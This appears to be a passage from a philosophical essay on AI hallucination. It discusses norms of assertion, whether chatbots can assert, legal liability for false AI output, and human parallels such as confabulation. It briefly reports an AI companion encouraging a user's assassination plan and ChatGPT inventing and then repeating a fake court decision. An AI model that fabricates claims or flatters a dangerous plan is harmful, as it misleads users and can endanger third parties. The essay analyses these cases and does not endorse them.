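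In *Must we know what we say?*, Weiner (2005) replies that people can properly assert things they do not know. His main examples are predictions and conclusions about the past. He explains Williamson's evidence for the knowledge norm with the truth norm and the conversational rules that govern all speech. In *Norms of Assertion*, Lackey (2007) also rejects the knowledge norm, because some speakers assert what they don't know without deserving criticism. One example is a creationist who teaches evolution well. She has excellent grounds for what she teaches, but she doesn't know it because she doesn't believe it.

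The three norms give different verdicts on the package:

| The assistant says "Tuesday" | Truth norm | Reasonable-to-believe norm | Knowledge norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It has the record, and the package arrives** | Kept | Kept | Kept, if anyone can know a delivery date in advance |
| **It has the record, but the van breaks down** | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| **It has the wrong package's record, but the date happens to be right** | Kept | Kept | Broken |
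| **It has no record, but the package arrives** | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| **It has no record, and the package does not arrive** | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The lucky guess breaks the knowledge norm but not the truth norm, so whether it breaks a rule depends partly on which norm is right. A defender of the truth norm can still criticise the guess, because anyone who must say only true things also needs evidence for what they say. By guessing, the assistant needlessly risked breaking the rule, like someone who slams a door beside a sleeping baby without waking it.

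The lucky guess and the false answer based on the record both break the knowledge norm, so the norm alone does not make lack of warrant a separate fault. Williamson distinguishes the two cases by whether the speaker has an excuse. A speaker who reasonably believed that they knew has an excuse for saying something false, while a speaker who guessed has none, even if the guess was right. Critics, including Lackey, object that this adds to the senses in which an assertion can be proper.

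Only the reasonable-to-believe norm makes lack of warrant itself the fault, and a well-supported false claim doesn't violate that norm. But under all three accounts, the assistant that guessed is more at fault than the one that consulted the record.

Assertion may not have a special norm. *No norm of assertion* points out that Williamson gives little direct argument for one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes a view on which assertions are subject only to the norms that govern actions in general. On that view, making up a delivery date would still be careless, because customers plan their day around it.

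### Can a rule bind a system that asserts nothing?

If language models don't assert anything, their guesses can't break a norm of assertion. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, review the evidence on whether chatbots make assertions. The evidence that they do is that part of a chatbot's function is to inform people, and that it can switch between stating facts and telling stories, and defend, explain or retract what it has written. The evidence against is that it may not understand its sentences, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what its listeners think, or stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

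In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) concentrate on the norms, arguing that an asserter must produce output whose function is to describe things, and that others must be able to sanction the asserter. They think that models trained to be correct may meet the first requirement but fail the second. Listeners can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of its credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report bad readings. It responds to complaints, but in their view neither it nor a chatbot has interests that a loss of credibility could harm.

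Schlangen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that only persons can assert and that chatbots therefore produce only "loose talk". *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests that philosophers could instead develop a more abstract notion of assertion that applies to machines. Williams and Bayne doubt that such a notion would improve on existing theories.

Other philosophers look for a middle position. Philip Nickel compares a machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks the words, but he makes the request. This comparison fits an AI system that issues traffic fines for a police department. It is harder to say whose assertion an ordinary chatbot would be passing on, since nobody has decided what it will write. Fintan Mallory suggests that users pretend to talk with a fictional character. Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot no closer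 to a speaker than a pocket calculator is.

Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" The child has some of the abilities that assertion requires and others only in part. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think chatbots are capable of it. Marsili likewise holds that machine utterances meet different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. Green and Michel argued in 2022 that asserting, like promising and betting, does not come in degrees.

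In *Do LLMs Speak?* (2025), Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A model responds to norms when it adjusts an answer after a correction. To own them, it would have to treat its claims as commitments for which others can hold it accountable, which Leighton thinks models cannot do.

A norm can be a standard for a model's output even if the model cannot break it in the way a person can. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an argument about airport announcements. If a human employee's announcement is an assertion, why isn't the same announcement an assertion when a computer makes it? Whatever the answer, passengers need the gate number to come from the airport's data. We can also call a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees faulty, without implying misconduct, even when the room happens to be at 20 degrees.

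The knowledge norm is a poor standard for this purpose. Knowledge is usually thought to require belief, so if models have no beliefs, "Paris is the capital of France" would fail the norm along with every guess. Lackey's norm is easier to adapt, because her example of the creationist teacher shows that a speaker can pass on a well-supported claim without believing it. Applied to a model, her norm would require that the evidence or method behind an answer make it reasonable for someone to believe the answer.

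### Who answers for a groundless claim?

Defamation law treats falsehood and fault separately. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, fault traditionally depends on whether the defendant knew a statement was false, recklessly disregarded the truth, or was negligent. Because an algorithm cannot have the required state of mind, courts may instead ask whether the company was reckless in designing or deploying the model, or failed to correct a falsehood after learning of it.

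In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 although ChatGPT had made up damaging claims about a real person. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* explains that the court considered the context. ChatGPT's output had included a warning that it could not open the linked legal complaint, and the journalist using it worked out within about ninety minutes that the claims were untrue. Showing that ChatGPT had made up a harmful falsehood was therefore not enough to win the case.

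A Munich court ruled on 9 June 2026 that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries, according to Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*. Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, reports that the summaries had falsely described two publishers as scams with a history of fraud. Google argued that it had told users to double-check its answers, but this did not persuade the court, and Google plans to appeal. Boyd compares this defence to that of a friend who gives confident but wrong directions after remarking that nobody is perfect. The remark would not excuse the friend, because it gives no reason to doubt these directions in particular.

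Boyd also points out that companies describe their chatbots in conflicting ways. Google argued that its AI only conveyed what other people had written, while Character Technologies, the company behind a chatbot implicated in a teenager's suicide, argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. Courts rejected both arguments.

The responsibility test partly separates falsity from lack of warrant. A false statement causes the harm a plaintiff complains of, and how it came about helps determine who is to blame. A groundless statement that turns out to be true normally gives nobody a claim for defamation, but a customer can still complain that an assistant made up a date, even if the date was correct.

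Blaming the company may not account for everything a speaker owes a listener. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot itself. If so, either chatbots do not really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility. The Munich ruling suggests that courts can assign legal liability without deciding between the two.

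### Three arguments that they are only errors

Osler (2025) notes in *Hallucinating with AI* that some writers want to call hallucinations simply errors, because "hallucination" makes them sound like an amusing quirk. Kalai and colleagues' theorem gives this view a mathematical basis by tracing false output to ordinary classification errors. However, the theorem leaves out lucky guesses, so it cannot show that lucky guesses are errors of the same kind. Their birthday example also explains the model's wrong dates by pointing to facts it had no way to learn, which is much the same as saying that it lacked warrant.

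A more serious objection is that lack of warrant is just unreliability, applied to a single answer. Calling a guess unwarranted may only mean that guesses of that kind are usually wrong. A reliabilist can accept most of this, but unwarranted claims still aren't always false, because an unreliable method sometimes gives true answers.

Reliability also has to be measured over the right set of answers. Suppose an assistant consults the carrier's record for half of its customers and guesses for the rest. If the record is right 95 per cent of the time and the guesses 20 per cent, the assistant is right 57.5 per cent of the time overall, which describes neither group of answers. Useful figures require separating the answers that came from the record from the guesses, which means separating warranted answers from unwarranted ones. Warrant may therefore be reducible to the reliability of a narrowly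 described method, but measuring that reliability still requires the distinction.

Emily Bender's argument would remove the distinction. As Furze explains it, Bender and her collaborators hold that a model generates its good and bad answers by the same probabilistic process. On this view, only readers can tell what is true from what is made up.

A model does pick its next token in the same general way whether or not it has the carrier's record, but people also use the same brain to remember and to guess. The important difference is whether an answer depends on evidence, and this can vary between two answers from the same network. In Bronder's experiment, Qwen3-32B kept or withdrew its claims depending on a single character in the evidence it received. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

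Furze makes a similar distinction while defending Bender's view, writing that a model is reliable on well-documented facts, where the probable continuation is also the true one, but has "nothing solid underneath" its answers about obscure ones. Bender's argument does show that next-token prediction itself cannot be what separates the two kinds of answer. The distinction may also be blurred, because a model's training can support an answer strongly, weakly or hardly at all.

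### Claims that nobody has finished making

Isabella Langwei argues that fluent AI statements are usually "unfinished claims" in a "pre-verificational state", rather than sound or defective pieces of knowledge. In her view, knowledge requires more than truth, because when a claim fails, people must be able to trace the failure to its sources, its reasons and someone who bears responsibility. An AI system is not a legal or moral person, so no one bears responsibility for its statements until a human takes them up. A later paper, under the name Lanagwei, adds that knowledge needs forms of mutual adjustment and recognition that text alone cannot provide, and draws a contrast with *pasibutbut*, a ritual of the Bunun people of Taiwan.

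The view explains why a chatbot's answer can seem to belong to nobody. It accounts less well for answers that are already false. Google's summaries were wrong about the two publishers from the moment they appeared, before any court or employee took responsibility for them. If they had been neither true nor false until then, the publishers would have had nothing to complain about. Langwei could reply that "unfinished" describes a statement's place in human inquiry, not its truth value. But then a statement can be both unfinished and false, so the view cannot replace the distinction between truth and error.

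Accepting responsibility for a claim does not give it warrant. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the brief citing *Varghese* was true and correct. The court could therefore hold him responsible, but his declaration did nothing to support the invented decision. A claim can also have warrant before anyone vouches for it, as when an assistant answers "Tuesday" after reading it in the carrier's record.

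Langwei proposes making every sentence traceable, because a paragraph can hide an unsupported causal claim among acceptable ones. This would help readers find where an answer went wrong. But a sentence may be too large a unit, since the three parts of a cited claim can fail separately. It can also be too small, because paltering can mislead readers even when every sentence is well supported.

### What people do too

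*New sources of inaccuracy?* argues that AI hallucinations differ in kind from human misinformation because they involve no belief or intention, they often have no identifiable author, and users help produce them through their prompts. But each of these features has a human precedent.

Students guess when an exam doesn't penalise wrong answers, and a correct guess doesn't show knowledge, whether it comes from a student or a model. But the student usually knows it was a guess and can admit it afterwards. A bluffer also lacks grounds but hides this to seem well informed. Bluffing requires an intention that a model may not have, although the model's confident wording can have the same effect on a reader.

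Confabulation is a closer comparison. Some people with damaged memories fill the gaps with detailed stories, and healthy people can explain a choice with reasons that had nothing to do with it. Both normally believe what they say and are not trying to deceive anyone. The comparison is limited because a model may not believe anything.

Rumours, like hallucinations, can lack an identifiable author. Someone who passes one on may not know where it began, and hearing it from several people can make it seem well founded even if they all got it from one source. Haber (2026) warns that fabricated citations similarly gain legitimacy as they pass through lawyers' files, court opinions and academic databases.

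Human listeners can also shape what they hear, for example by asking a witness leading questions. Osler describes a more disturbing case from December 2021, when Jaswant Singh Chail told his AI companion on the app Replika that he was a trained assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It assured him that he was "well trained" and that his plan was viable. A human friend could have encouraged the delusion too, but few friends are available at any hour and agree so readily.

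AI is therefore distinctive mainly because it combines features that people show separately. One is scale. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* observes that a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it, whereas an AI developer cannot review everything its model writes. Another is uniform fluency. A person who is guessing may hesitate, speak vaguely or run out of details, but a model can describe an invented court decision as smoothly as a real one.

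Asking "How do you know?" is also less useful with a model than with a person, who may admit to not having checked. A model may repeat its invention, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*, and even if it withdraws the claim, it cannot reliably explain how it produced it.

Machines are easier to examine than people in one respect. An investigator can change the carrier's record and run the same request again to see whether the answer changes. An investigator can't do this with a clerk, because nobody can return the clerk to the moment before answering.
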